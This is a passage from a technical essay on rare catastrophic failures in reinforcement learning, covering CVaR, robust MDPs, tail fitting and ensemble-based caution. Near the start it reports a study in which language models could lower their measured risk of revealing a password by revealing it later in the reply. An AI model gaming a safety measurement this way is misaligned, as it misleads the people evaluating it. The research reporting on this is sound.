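| To make failures forecastable | 60 | 14 |
| To reduce risk directly | below 6 | 15 |
| To make failures forecastable, with forecasts rescaled | 75 | 52 |
| To reduce risk directly, with forecasts rescaled | below 6 | 26 |

Because the errors are squared, a factor of 60 means the typical error shrank about eightfold, and a factor of 14 means it shrank about fourfold. In the gridworld, ordinary training for higher returns did as well as the new training until the researchers rescaled each method's forecasts to fit its past errors. The new training also made both systems safer, lowering the highest chance of revealing a password by about 40 orders of magnitude and cutting the gridworld agent's worst shortfall in return to less than a third.

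This also explains how training can help with a missing kind of input. The line still contains no information about the optimised prompts, but training lowers their scores until they fall near the line. This works only if the training data includes optimised prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models on new passwords and new maps, but only with the kinds of prompt and map used in training. Training also requires scores for a set of inputs as large as the deployment being simulated, so it is useful mainly when developers need many later forecasts from small tests.

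A model can also learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first word of the reply, so a model might have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it revealed the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the password came after the first word. After training, it revealed the password in none.

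Results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version that kept each score close to its original value reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. None of the trained models had more than 8 billion parameters.

### Could any of these methods have warned the turkey?

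The failure predictor could have warned the turkey only if the turkey had dated records of earlier flocks. Every turkey on the farm dies in the same way, regardless of how clever it is, so the assumption that weaker agents fail in the same way as stronger ones would hold well.

Extrapolation needs a score that rises as the danger approaches. The turkey's meals don't provide one, because a meal on day 1,000 gives no more warning of slaughter than a meal on day 1. Its weight might have served as a score if it knew the weight at which farmers sell their birds. The robot's engineers can measure how far its wheels slip on each crossing and extrapolate from slips to falls. That would help them predict falls on wet leaves, but probably not on ice if the robot has only crossed a dry bridge.

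Wu and Hilton's study of activations suggests that examining the mechanism that will cause a disaster could give a different kind of warning. Engineers can inspect a neural network this way, whereas the turkey had no access to the farmer's plans. So far, this has worked only for single-word outputs from very small models, and the engineers have to specify which failure they are looking for.

Training for forecastable failures would have required examples of slaughter days. Importance sampling has a similar limit for the robot. If its simulator has only summer weather, the probability P(x) of every icy start is zero, so the estimated failure rate leaves out falls on ice.

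## Does it help to train for bad outcomes?

Training for bad outcomes helps when those outcomes occur in training but ordinary training gives them too little weight. Engineers can make the agent's worst episodes count for more in its objective, or make bad conditions come up more often in training. Neither protects the agent from a kind of disaster that is missing from its data and that its designers did not think of.

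### Judging a policy by its worst episodes

Risk-averse reinforcement learning often replaces the average return with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst given share of returns. For a return R and a share α,

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

where q_α is the cut-off below which the worst share α of returns lies. Suppose ten trips by the delivery robot return

10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 6, 2 and −20.

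The mean is 5.2. The CVaR at 20% is the average of the two worst trips, −9, and the CVaR at 10% is −20. The value at risk, a term from finance, is the cut-off itself, which is 2 at the 20% level. It would still be 2 if the worst trip had returned −2,000, but the CVaR at 20% would fall to −999.

Changing the objective can change the robot's route. If the footbridge were icy on one day in 1,000 instead of one in 200, crossing it would return about 9 points on average, so a robot trained to maximize its average return would cross. But the worst 5% of crossings would average about −10, so a robot trained to maximize that figure, the CVaR at 5%, would take the long way round, which returns 8 points. It would average about one point less per trip but never fall into the canal.

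Ordinary training can also favour taking risks that often end badly. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) uses a betting game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average result, about 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74% of games. An agent that adopted this strategy would have learned the game correctly, so only a different objective would make it more careful.

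### When the disaster is not in the sample

CVaR doesn't help the agent in the two-action example. After 10,000 tries without a disaster, every observed return from the risky action is 11, so the worst 5% also average 11. The safe action returns 10, so the risk-averse agent still takes the risky one. The true CVaR of the risky action at 5% is about −189. Averaging over a smaller share of the returns makes no difference, because even the worst observed return is 11.

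If one disaster had occurred, the ordinary average would have fallen to −89 and the agent would have rejected the risky action even without CVaR. So CVaR changes nothing in this example, whether or not the disaster occurs. It matters when disasters occur in training but are too rare or too mild to outweigh the everyday gains.

### Learning the spread of returns

An ordinary value estimate Q(s, a) is a single number. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole range of returns that could follow action a in state s. If Z(s, a) is the random return, the algorithm adjusts its estimate until Z(s, a) has the same distribution as

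r + γZ(s′, a′),

where r is the next reward and a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. One common algorithm, QR-DQN, represents the distribution by a fixed number of quantiles, such as the returns that 1%, 3% and 5% of outcomes fall below. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that measuring risk is then a matter of choosing which quantiles to average and how to weight them. For CVaR at 10%, the agent averages the lowest tenth.

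The calculation is easy, but the learned quantiles may be wrong. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, checked them for 33 agents that played MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for moments when a network predicted a trade-off between its two best actions, with one better in bad outcomes and the other in good ones. For each action, Prasad restarted the game 2,000 times from that moment and compared the real returns with the network's estimate.

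The restarts refuted 40% to 95% of the largest reported trade-offs, depending on the game and the algorithm. They confirmed none of the trade-offs at 1,617 audited moments. In some Breakout positions the ball was already lost and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, yet the network still reported a difference in risk. The audit could detect real risks. In a test corridor with coin-flip gambles of known size, it confirmed 97% of the trade-offs, and the network had ranked them almost correctly.

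Acting on the learned CVaR gave mixed results. The table covers QR-DQN at moments when the network predicted large trade-offs and the restarts showed that one action had a better CVaR.

| Game | Learned CVaR chose the safer action | Choosing by the mean alone did so |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% |

Prasad found no way to identify the kind of game from the network alone. Training agents to maximise CVaR did not correct their estimates either, as the restarts still refuted 88% to 98% of their largest reported trade-offs. Part of the explanation resembles the optimizer's curse, because selecting the largest reported risks also selects the largest errors.

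These errors are false alarms, but the turkey's problem is that it gets no warning before a disaster. Prasad's method would rarely detect a missing warning, because a disaster that happens once in 100,000 tries has a 98% chance of never occurring in 2,000 restarts. An early version of the audit was even less informative because copying the game also copied its random-number generator. Every restart replayed the same future, so the games appeared to contain no risk. Prasad noticed the mistake only because a game with random events was behaving predictably.

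### Training that ignores success

The standard way to train a policy for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α of them and adjust the policy to do better on those. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues showed that this can prevent the agent from learning at all, a problem they called "blindness to success".

Their example was a maze with a goal worth 16 points, in which the agent loses a point for each step, up to 32 points. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes away an average of 32 points. The short path is better on average, but the long path around the zone has the better CVaR at 5%. During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. None of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the algorithm learned nothing from them.

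Most of the worst episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and returned exactly −32. The algorithm weights each episode it keeps by R − q_α, the distance between its return and the cut-off. When all the worst returns are equal, this distance is zero and the policy stops changing. Greenberg and colleagues proved that this can last a very long time. If a quarter of episodes tie for the lowest return and each training step uses 400 episodes, the chance that the policy starts changing again within a million steps is below one in ten million.

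The researchers first trained the agent on all the episodes, then gradually narrowed training to the worst 5%. This alone led the agent to prefer the short path. It learned the long path only when the researchers also made guards that imposed large penalties more common in training.

Later methods keep every episode without changing the conditions. Mead and colleagues replace any return above a cap with the cap itself. With a cap of 2, the robot's ten trips above would count as nine 2s and one −20. Raising a return from 6 to 10 would then add nothing to the total, while raising one from −20 to 2 would add 22 points. They proved that if the cap equals the cut-off q_α of the policy with the best CVaR, the policy with the best capped average also has the best CVaR. That cut-off is usually unknown, so their algorithm estimates it during training.

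Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, compared several of these methods in a similar maze. Each update used 20 episodes and a share of 10%, so the standard method learned from only two episodes per update, and it failed. Return capping earned high returns but did not settle on the safer path in all ten runs, even with the correct cap. Luo and Delage's method adds a second objective, which improves individual quantiles of the return and can learn from every episode. It quickly settled on the safer path. In a simulated moon landing with a large random bonus or penalty for touching down on the right, it was the only method that learned to land on the left almost every time.

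These improvements are in learning from risks that the agent meets often. The random amount in the landing task applies to every successful landing on the right, so the agent can detect the randomness after a few such landings. The results provide little evidence about learning from a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 episodes.

### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a CVaR when very few observations lie in the tail. Jones and colleagues used the theory to forecast failures from tests, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, used it as a training objective. The method chooses a threshold u and looks at how far the losses above it exceed it. If u is high enough, the chance that such a loss exceeds u by more than y is approximately

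(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the excess losses and ξ sets how fat the tail is. Their CVaR is about the size of losses, so it averages the largest ones. If a share p of losses exceeds u, the average of the worst share α is

u + [σ/(1 − ξ)] × [1 + ((p/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ].

For example, suppose 5% of losses exceed 10, with σ = 4 and ξ = 0.25. The worst 0.1% of losses then average about 51. The training program can estimate this average from all the losses above 10, rather than from the worst 0.1% alone. But the estimate is sensitive to the fitted shape ξ, and would rise to about 80 if ξ were 0.4.

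Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained neural networks to limit a bank's loss on an option it had sold. The bank must pay the buyer if a share that now costs 100 ends above 140. Each day for 63 days, the policy decides how many shares to hold as protection. The simulated price occasionally jumps, usually upwards by a large amount. They trained two versions of the policy, both to reduce the average of the worst 0.1% of losses. Training used those losses directly for one version and the fitted curve for the other.

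The researchers tested both policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths chosen because they led to payouts in the highest 0.1%.

| Hedging error (higher is worse) | Direct CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
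| Extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Performance improved on extreme paths without visibly worsening on ordinary ones. The improvement held with 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths, although more data did not steadily improve either policy. With 50,000 paths, the worst 0.1% contains only 50 losses, so the curve is most useful where direct estimates are noisiest. Because the extreme paths are rare, a mean improvement of 7.46 on them changes the overall average by less than 0.01.

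The method assumes that losses beyond the data follow the fitted curve. The program also keeps ξ below one half, which rules out the fattest tails. Taleb's tail exponent alpha corresponds to 1/ξ, so this limit assumes that alpha is above 2, although alpha is hard to estimate. The simulator in this experiment included price jumps, so the policy could learn from them. In the two-action example, the program has no tail to fit because all 10,000 returns are identical.

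### Limiting how often things go wrong

CVaR reflects both how often bad episodes occur and how bad they are, so it can rank policies differently from a count of failures. Suppose a company allows a cost of 50 per episode. Over 100 episodes, one policy costs 60 in ten of them and 40 in the rest. A second costs 500 in one and 40 in the rest. The worst 10% of episodes average 60 for the first policy and 86 for the second, so the first is better by CVaR, but it breaks the limit ten times as often. The appropriate measure depends on whether all breaches are equally unacceptable, regardless of size.

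*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) trained agents to respect such limits while defending a simulated company network. Restoring an infected computer removes the intruder but takes the computer offline, and Silva allowed 50 restorations per episode. Every method trained only on the security reward exceeded the limit in every episode, averaging 311 to 430 restorations.

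Silva then added a penalty for each restoration, and training raised the penalty while the agents were over the limit and lowered it when they were under. The average fell from 355.4 to 15.5, and the agents broke the limit in 0.3% of episodes. A more elaborate system, which also used CVaR to give the worst episodes extra weight, averaged 48.2 and broke the limit in 13.8% of episodes. It had several other new components, so CVaR may not have caused the extra breaches. But the result shows that adding a tail-risk measure doesn't guarantee fewer breaches, and that the average can be just under a limit even when many episodes exceed it.

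### Making bad conditions more common

Changing the objective doesn't change the agent's experience. Greenberg and colleagues also changed that experience, with a sampler that learns which conditions lead to low returns and selects them more often. Their method reweights the results to correct for this oversampling, as importance sampling does in testing.

In the driving task, a car had to closely follow an erratic driver for 30 seconds, and that driver braked hard in about 4% of episodes. The sampler made hard braking and turns more common in training. The resulting policy's average penalty over the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than with either ordinary training or standard CVaR training. It kept a greater distance and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinary policy had.

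In another of their tasks, a policy allocated computer servers to handle requests, and caution meant running more of them. The ordinary policy kept four servers running and was slow during sudden peaks. The policy from standard CVaR training kept eight running all the time. The policy trained with the new sampler kept five running in quiet periods and added more when a peak came.

Domain randomisation, a simpler approach, varies the simulator's conditions at random between episodes. The delivery robot's engineers might vary friction, wind and light. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they moved the coin in a small share of CoinRun levels, which greatly reduced their agents' tendency to run past it. The effect on ordinary performance depends partly on what the agent can observe. If a tenth of the robot's training trips are icy and it can't detect ice, it will avoid the footbridge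 all year. If it has a thermometer, it can learn to cross on warm days and go round on cold ones.

Engineers can also combine varied conditions with a risk-averse objective. According to *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), the 2016 method EPOpt does this by drawing episodes from a collection of simulated models and training on the worst episodes.

Adversarial training replaces random variation with an opponent that learns to make the agent fail. Mead and colleagues point out that the resulting policy's risk aversion is hard to judge because it depends on the opponent's strength. The defence can also be narrow. After nine rounds of training against attackers, KataGo was still vulnerable to new versions of the same attack.

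*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods under many kinds of disturbance. It has more than 60 tasks, mostly in robotics and control, and can alter what the agent observes, what it does or how its environment behaves. The changes can be random or adversarial. In one version, a language model receives the task, the current state and the reward, then gives the agent a false state. Existing methods often fell short on difficult tasks, even when the benchmark disturbed only one part of the process. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because researchers usually design robust policies for a single type of disturbance.

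### Choosing a worst case

A robust Markov decision process makes the range of possible conditions explicit. Instead of one set of transition probabilities P, the designers specify a collection U of them, called the uncertainty set. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [min over P in U of E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)].

For the footbridge, U might contain every chance of slipping from zero up to some limit p. The worst-case return from crossing is then 10 − 1,010p. After 1,000 crossings without a slip, the rule of three gives p = 0.3%, so the worst case is about 7 points and the robot goes the long way round. After 1,600, the worst case is about 8.1 points, so the robot crosses. It will cross in winter too, even if all 1,600 crossings took place in summer.

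The same approach gives the right answer in the two-action example. After 10,000 tries without a disaster, the chance of one could still be as high as 0.03%, which gives the risky action a worst-case average of about −289. The robust agent therefore takes the safe action, even though the risky one had the better average and CVaR in its record. It can do this because the designers specified that a loss of 1,000,000 was possible, which could not have been inferred from the 10,000 returns.

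This kind of protection can greatly reduce average reward. If the real chance of disaster were one in ten million, the risky action would be worth 10.9 on average, and the robust agent would give up 0.9 points on every try until it had seen about three million tries without a disaster. A larger uncertainty set would lengthen the wait. Many standard solution methods also let the worst case occur independently in every state, so a robot that crosses ten bridges has to plan as if all ten were at their most slippery.

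Greenberg and colleagues note that optimising CVaR is equivalent to a robust optimisation problem. CVaR at 20% is the lowest average that reweighting the outcomes can give if no outcome's probability can grow more than fivefold. For the ten trips above, that puts half of the weight on 2 and half on −20, which gives −9. An outcome with a probability of zero stays at zero after reweighting, so CVaR leaves out disasters missing from the record. An uncertainty set can include those disasters, but someone has to add them.

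Changing the agent's experience has the same requirement. Greenberg and colleagues' sampler could make hard braking more common because the simulator's driver was able to brake hard. An adversary can change only what its designers let it change, and the controlled shocks in Jin and Lee's antifragile proposal also need a source. Designers do not have to foresee the exact event, though. Training on wet leaves might prepare the robot for ice, because both reduce friction. Researchers could check this by leaving whole kinds of disturbance out of training and testing on them afterward.

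### Rats and rare punishments

In one experiment, 20 rats chose between common small penalties and rare large ones. Each rat could poke its nose into any of four holes, which gave it either sugar pellets or a time-out during which it could not earn more. Two of the holes gave time-outs that averaged 9.3 seconds and never exceeded 15. The other two usually gave slightly shorter time-outs, averaging 8.7 seconds, but on rare occasions gave one of 240 seconds. One hole in each pair usually gave fewer pellets than the other but on rare occasions gave 80.

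Over 41 sessions, 13 of the rats mostly kept to the two holes without the extreme time-out, even though this meant longer everyday time-outs and often smaller everyday rewards. They sought the jackpot much less consistently. After an extreme time-out, rats tended to avoid the risky holes slightly more over their next ten choices, but a jackpot had no clear effect.

The researchers compared ordinary Q-learning with models that add a separate term to a hole's value if the hole can produce an extreme outcome. These models fitted 17 of the 20 rats better than ordinary Q-learning did. Most of them left extreme outcomes out of the running averages of gains and losses, so a long series of ordinary results could not dilute their effect.

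Another explanation is possible, because the researchers put the two holes without extreme time-outs in the positions that each rat already liked best. A fixed dislike of the other two holes would therefore look the same in the model as a fear of extreme time-outs. But the rats changed many of their choices after training, and some often used their least favourite hole, so position can't be the whole explanation.

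If the separate term is real, it suggests that an agent should store rare disasters apart from its ordinary averages, as Lipton and colleagues do with their permanent list of dangerous states. Every rat had experienced the extreme time-out at least four times in training, so the experiment does not suggest that rats avoid dangers they have never met. Separate storage would not have helped the turkey, which had no experience of slaughter to store.

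## Can an agent learn caution from its own uncertainty?

An agent can learn caution from its own uncertainty if it can tell when its estimates are unreliable and has a safer option. The usual method is to train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In small experiments, agents have learned this way to ask for help or slow down without being told which actions were safe. The method fails when a danger looks familiar, because the networks then agree but are all wrong.

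### Measuring disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task. Each model starts from different random weights and is trained on the examples in a different order, or on a different random sample of them (bootstrapping). Where examples are plentiful, training pushes the models towards similar answers. Elsewhere their answers depend more on each model's starting weights, so they tend to spread out. Researchers use this spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

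There are two common ways to make an agent act on it. If Q₁ to Q_K are the networks' value estimates for an action, the agent can subtract a penalty that grows with their disagreement,

mean(Q₁, …, Q_K) − λ × standard deviation(Q₁, …, Q_K),

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. Or it can use the lowest estimate,

min(Q₁, …, Q_K).

Suppose the delivery robot has five networks, all trained in summer, and all five estimate that the long way round is worth 8 points. One autumn morning, wet leaves cover the footbridge, and none of the networks was trained with leaves on the bridge. In winter, an invisible film of ice covers the bridge.

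| | Dry bridge | Wet leaves | Invisible ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 | 4, 7, 9, 11, 14 | 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1, 10.2 |
| Mean | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Mean minus penalty (λ = 1) | 9.9 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Lowest estimate | 9.8 | 4 | 9.8 |

A robot that used the mean would cross in all three cases. A robot with either form of caution goes the long way round when it sees leaves. It still crosses on ice, because its cameras show a dry bridge and the five networks' predictions agree.

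The choice of λ also matters, because for the leaves, any value below about 0.3 sends the robot over the bridge. The summer data contain no leaves, so they can't show whether crossing is a mistake.

### Does disagreement reveal the unfamiliar?

Several groups have tested whether uncertainty estimates can separate familiar situations from new ones in reinforcement learning. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) compared bootstrapped estimates with dropout, which needs less computation. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much its outputs vary. Both methods could help identify new situations, but the bootstrapped estimates tended to be more reliable during training.

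*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tests how well three uncertainty methods detect unfamiliar situations. It creates these situations by changing the physics of standard simulated tasks or corrupting the images an agent receives. Ensembles detected the changes best, and their performance varied least from one task to another.

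*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed flagging any state and action whose Q-value uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is that training reduces uncertainty about the situations it covers and leaves uncertainty high everywhere else. With a threshold of 1, the robot's detector would flag the leaves but miss the ice.

The second half of that reasoning is doubtful. Networks generalise, so training on one situation also changes their answers in others, and it can shift all the networks' answers in the same direction. Rocha and colleagues found ensembles that were confidently wrong far outside their training range. Better detection scores on a benchmark don't remove this doubt, because they depend on which changes the researchers made. An agent may easily detect a change in a simulator's gravity but be unable to detect a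 film of ice.

### Uncertainty that builds up over a trip

A trip involves many decisions, and the uncertainty about each one adds to the uncertainty about the whole. Zhou, Li and Wang (2019), in *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization*, calculated the total with an ensemble of learned simulators, each of which predicts the next state and reward. Their program works backwards from the end of a simulated trip:

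1. Give every simulator the same state and action.
2. For each simulator, add the reward it predicts to the estimated value of the state it predicts.
3. Take the variance of these sums. Call it d for this step.
4. Add d to the total for the later steps.

The uncertainty in the action's value is the square root of the total variance. If each of ten steps has a standard deviation of 1 point, the total variance is 10 and the uncertainty is √10, or about 3.2 points.

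Adding variances in this way assumes that the simulators' errors in different states are independent. If ice makes every pavement on the route slippery, the ten errors rise and fall together, and the true figure is 10 points instead of 3.2. Black swans often have a single cause that affects many states at once, so this method may understate the uncertainty when it is greatest.

When updating the policy, Zhou and colleagues maximised the expected improvement minus α times its standard deviation, which discourages large changes where the simulators disagree. When gathering new data, they instead added a bonus for this disagreement, so that the agent would explore places it knew little about. An agent's uncertainty can therefore lead to caution or exploration, depending on whether its designers penalise or reward it.

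### Pessimism about a fixed log

Curiosity doesn't help in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a log of past decisions. The agent can't test its estimates for actions missing from the log, so it tends to pick whichever of those actions it overrates most.

Two methods from 2020 became standard remedies. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, first learns an ensemble of simulators from the log and then trains a policy inside them. A learned simulator may let the robot drive through a wall, simply because no robot in the log ever hit one. MOPO therefore replaces the predicted reward r with

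r − λu(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the simulators' error. In practice, u is the largest spread that any one of the simulators predicts for its own output, so it isn't strictly a measure of disagreement.

Conservative Q-learning, by Aviral Kumar and colleagues, needs no ensemble. It adds a term to the training loss that, for each logged state, is proportional to

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − (average Q of the logged actions),

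where the sum runs over all actions. Suppose the log contains an action worth 8 and the network gives an unlogged action a value of 10. The term is then about 2.1. If training lowers the unlogged value to 6, the term falls to about 0.1. Training therefore pushes down high values that the log doesn't support.

Both teams tested their methods on D4RL, a standard collection of logs that includes data from simulated walking and running robots. Kumar and colleagues reported that conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, especially on complex logs that mixed several kinds of behaviour. MOPO did best on logs with varied behaviour and less well on logs from a single mediocre policy, perhaps because those logs contained too few different actions for its simulators to learn from.

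These gains are evidence that pessimism corrects overestimates of untried actions. The turkey instead overrates an action it has tried a thousand times. If the robot's log contains 10,000 summer crossings of the footbridge and no trips the long way round, a pessimistic method will lower its estimate for the long way, and the robot will favour the bridge even more strongly. Offline pessimism favours the actions in the log, which is safe only if the logged behaviour was safe and conditions stay the same.

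The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. Engineers could try several values of λ on the real robot and keep the best, but they usually choose offline learning to avoid such trials. The cautious agents in the experiments below also received no rewards after training, and they were sometimes too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough.

### Learning to be cautious

Most safe-training methods require someone to specify which states or actions are safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could work this out for itself. They trained agents in familiar worlds, then put them in new ones without further feedback. The new worlds had no official rewards, so the researchers judged the agents by their behavior.

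Their method has two parts. The first is an ensemble of networks that predict the reward for each action. The second is a procedure called k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, which works as follows:

1. Draw N reward networks at random from the ensemble.
2. Work out how much the current policy would earn according to each of them.
3. Keep the k networks that give the lowest totals, and average their rewards.
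4. Shift the policy towards the actions that would have earned more under that average.
5. Repeat with a fresh draw.

With k = N, the procedure optimises the policy for average reward. With k = 1 and N = 20, it optimises for the worst of twenty beliefs about the reward. For large N, it approximately maximises the CVaR at a share of k/N, but the bad cases are unfavourable beliefs about the reward instead of unlucky episodes.

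#### Asking for help

In the first task, an agent looked at a handwritten digit and chose one of eleven actions. Naming the digit correctly earned 1 point and naming it wrongly earned nothing. The eleventh action always earned 0.25 points, so the researchers thought of it as asking for help, though the agent saw only a numbered action. After the agent had trained on 60,000 digits, the researchers showed it pictures of clothes and letters.

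Suppose five networks estimate the reward for calling a boot a 7 at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. An ordinary policy guesses, because the mean estimate of 0.42 is higher than the guaranteed 0.25 for not guessing. A more cautious policy that uses only the lowest estimate takes the 0.25, since that estimate is 0.

An ordinary policy asked for help with about 2% of the clothes and 1% of the letters. When the procedure worked on one picture at a time, the most cautious policy, 1-of-20, asked for help with 89% of the clothes and 68% of the letters. When a single policy had to cover all the pictures at once, those figures fell to 29% and about 6%. A network that predicts a bad outcome for one boot may predict a good one for the next, so its average over thousands of pictures is rarely very bad.

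The 1-of-20 policy didn't ask for help with some letters, mostly ones like o, s, i and z that look like digits. Reading an o as a zero is reasonable, but it means the agent's caution depended on how a picture looked. Such caution doesn't help when a danger looks like something safe.

#### When the cautious action is less obvious

The second task removed the help action and made some guesses more dangerous than others. For action a, numbered from 0 to 9, a correct answer earned a + 1 points and a wrong one cost (a + 2)/9. A blind guess therefore loses 0.1 points on average whichever digit the agent names, since

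0.1 × (a + 1) − 0.9 × (a + 2)/9 = −0.1.

A wrong guess of 0 loses only 0.22 points, while a wrong guess of 9 loses 1.22, so the careful response to an unrecognisable picture is to guess a low digit. Policies that prepared for worse cases chose lower digits for the clothes. The differences were smaller for the letters, at least when one policy covered all the letters. A detector of unfamiliar pictures could not have solved this task alone, because there was no special safe action for it to trigger.

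The third task brought back the help action and added a signal in the input that showed whether help was available. Asking earned 0.05 points when it was available and lost 1.22, as much as the worst possible guess, when it wasn't. When help was available, the cautious policies asked for it on unfamiliar pictures much more often than the ordinary policies did. When it wasn't, the cautious policies never asked and named low digits instead.

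In the fourth task, an agent drove along a two-lane road in a small gridworld. It earned 1 point for each space forward, lost 2 for each space off the road, and lost points equal to twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. It could see two spaces ahead but drive at three spaces per turn. Obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but the researchers then put them on the road.

Ordinary policies kept driving at nearly full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. Nothing in training had shown that an obstacle on the road was harmful, but some of the networks predicted that the penalty for hitting obstacles at the roadside would also apply on the road. The procedure gave weight to those networks because they predicted the worst results. If hitting an obstacle had never been penalized in training, probably no network would have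 predicted a penalty, and the agent would have had no reason to slow down.

#### More data and more caution

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also repeated the first task with noisy rewards and different amounts of training data. With 600 digits, preparing for the worst networks didn't make the agent ask for help more often, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking gave a steady reward. With 6,000 digits it did, and the effect was stronger than with all 60,000. An agent needs enough experience to learn what is reliable, so more experience can sometimes make it more cautious instead of more confident like the turkey.

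### The price of caution and the limits of scale

The most cautious policy did worse on ordinary digits than a policy that used the average of ten networks. In the first task it asked for help with 2.8% of ordinary digits and named 96.9% of them correctly, compared with 99.4% for the averaging policy. If one picture in 200 were a piece of clothing, then out of 10,000 pictures the cautious policy would ask for help with about 45 of the 50 clothes and 282 of the 9,950 digits, so roughly six requests in seven would be unnecessary. In the third task, with help available, it named only 84% of ordinary digits correctly, while the averaging policy named 99%. Whether this is too much caution depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which the agent cannot learn for situations outside its training.

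The method needs a lot of computation for such simple problems. Each digit experiment required training 2,000 networks, enough to draw 20 new ones in each of 100 rounds, and this took about 50 hours on a graphics processor. The method also stores its policy as a table with an entry for every state, and must calculate exactly how well the policy does under each reward network. Neither is practical for a robot with cameras, so Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest replacing both with learned approximations.

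They proved that the procedure approaches the best cautious policy as the number of rounds T grows, with an error of at most

C/((1 − γ)T) + 4U√(2 ln(1/p)/T),

where U is the largest possible reward, γ the discount factor, p the accepted chance that the bound fails, and C a quantity that grows with √T. For the first task, with 100 rounds and p = 5%, this comes to about 1.6 points. The rewards there range only from 0 to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that point. The practical evidence is that the policies' scores had stopped improving well before the last round.

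A more basic limit is that the method handles only uncertainty about rewards and assumes the agent knows how its actions change the state. The paper opens with a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time, but snow is dangerous mostly because it changes how the car brakes and steers. This is uncertainty about transitions, which the paper leaves to future work because it makes cautious policies much harder to compute.

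### A plant that no network doubted

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) applied the method to a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earned a point for watering a dry plant and lost one for overwatering. It saw its rewards only in the left half of the room, as if its owner could watch only that side.

When the right half contained the same kind of plants, a single reward network generalised well, and the robot watered both sides properly. The researchers then put cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus lost the robot a point, but the robot never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, because its network had learned that watering dry things was good and nothing in the left half contradicted this.

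In a third room, the left half had both plants and cacti, and the right half added five unfamiliar species. The network received each species as a code of three numbers, with 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus. The researchers trained 500 reward networks and compared the policy from a single network with a 1-of-10 policy.

| Species in the right half | Waterings per episode, single network | 1-of-10 policy, relative to that |
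|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plant (1, 1, 0) | 4.13 | 1.16 times |
| Unfamiliar (1, 0, 0) | 4.01 | 0.19 times |
| Unfamiliar (1, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.41 times |
| Unfamiliar (0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.25 times |
| Unfamiliar (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1) | 0 | no change |

The cautious policy watered the unfamiliar species less and the ordinary plants slightly more, so caution had no visible downside in this experiment. The researchers attribute this to the ensemble being more accurate than a single network.

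The single-network policy watered the species coded 1, 0, 0 almost as often as an ordinary plant, although the figure varied widely between runs. This code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated the species as a "super-plant". A network that has learned to water when the first number is high, and not to water when the third is high, will water this species readily. The ensemble's uncertainty cut the watering by about four-fifths, but the cautious robot still watered the species about 0.8 times per episode, which would be far too often if watering it were fatal.

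At the other extreme, no policy watered the two species that shared the cactus's third number but lacked the plant's middle one. None of the five species had appeared in training, but the networks' outputs depended on which features they had learned to use, so a species could be new to the robot without looking new to its networks.

### Training an attitude to the unknown

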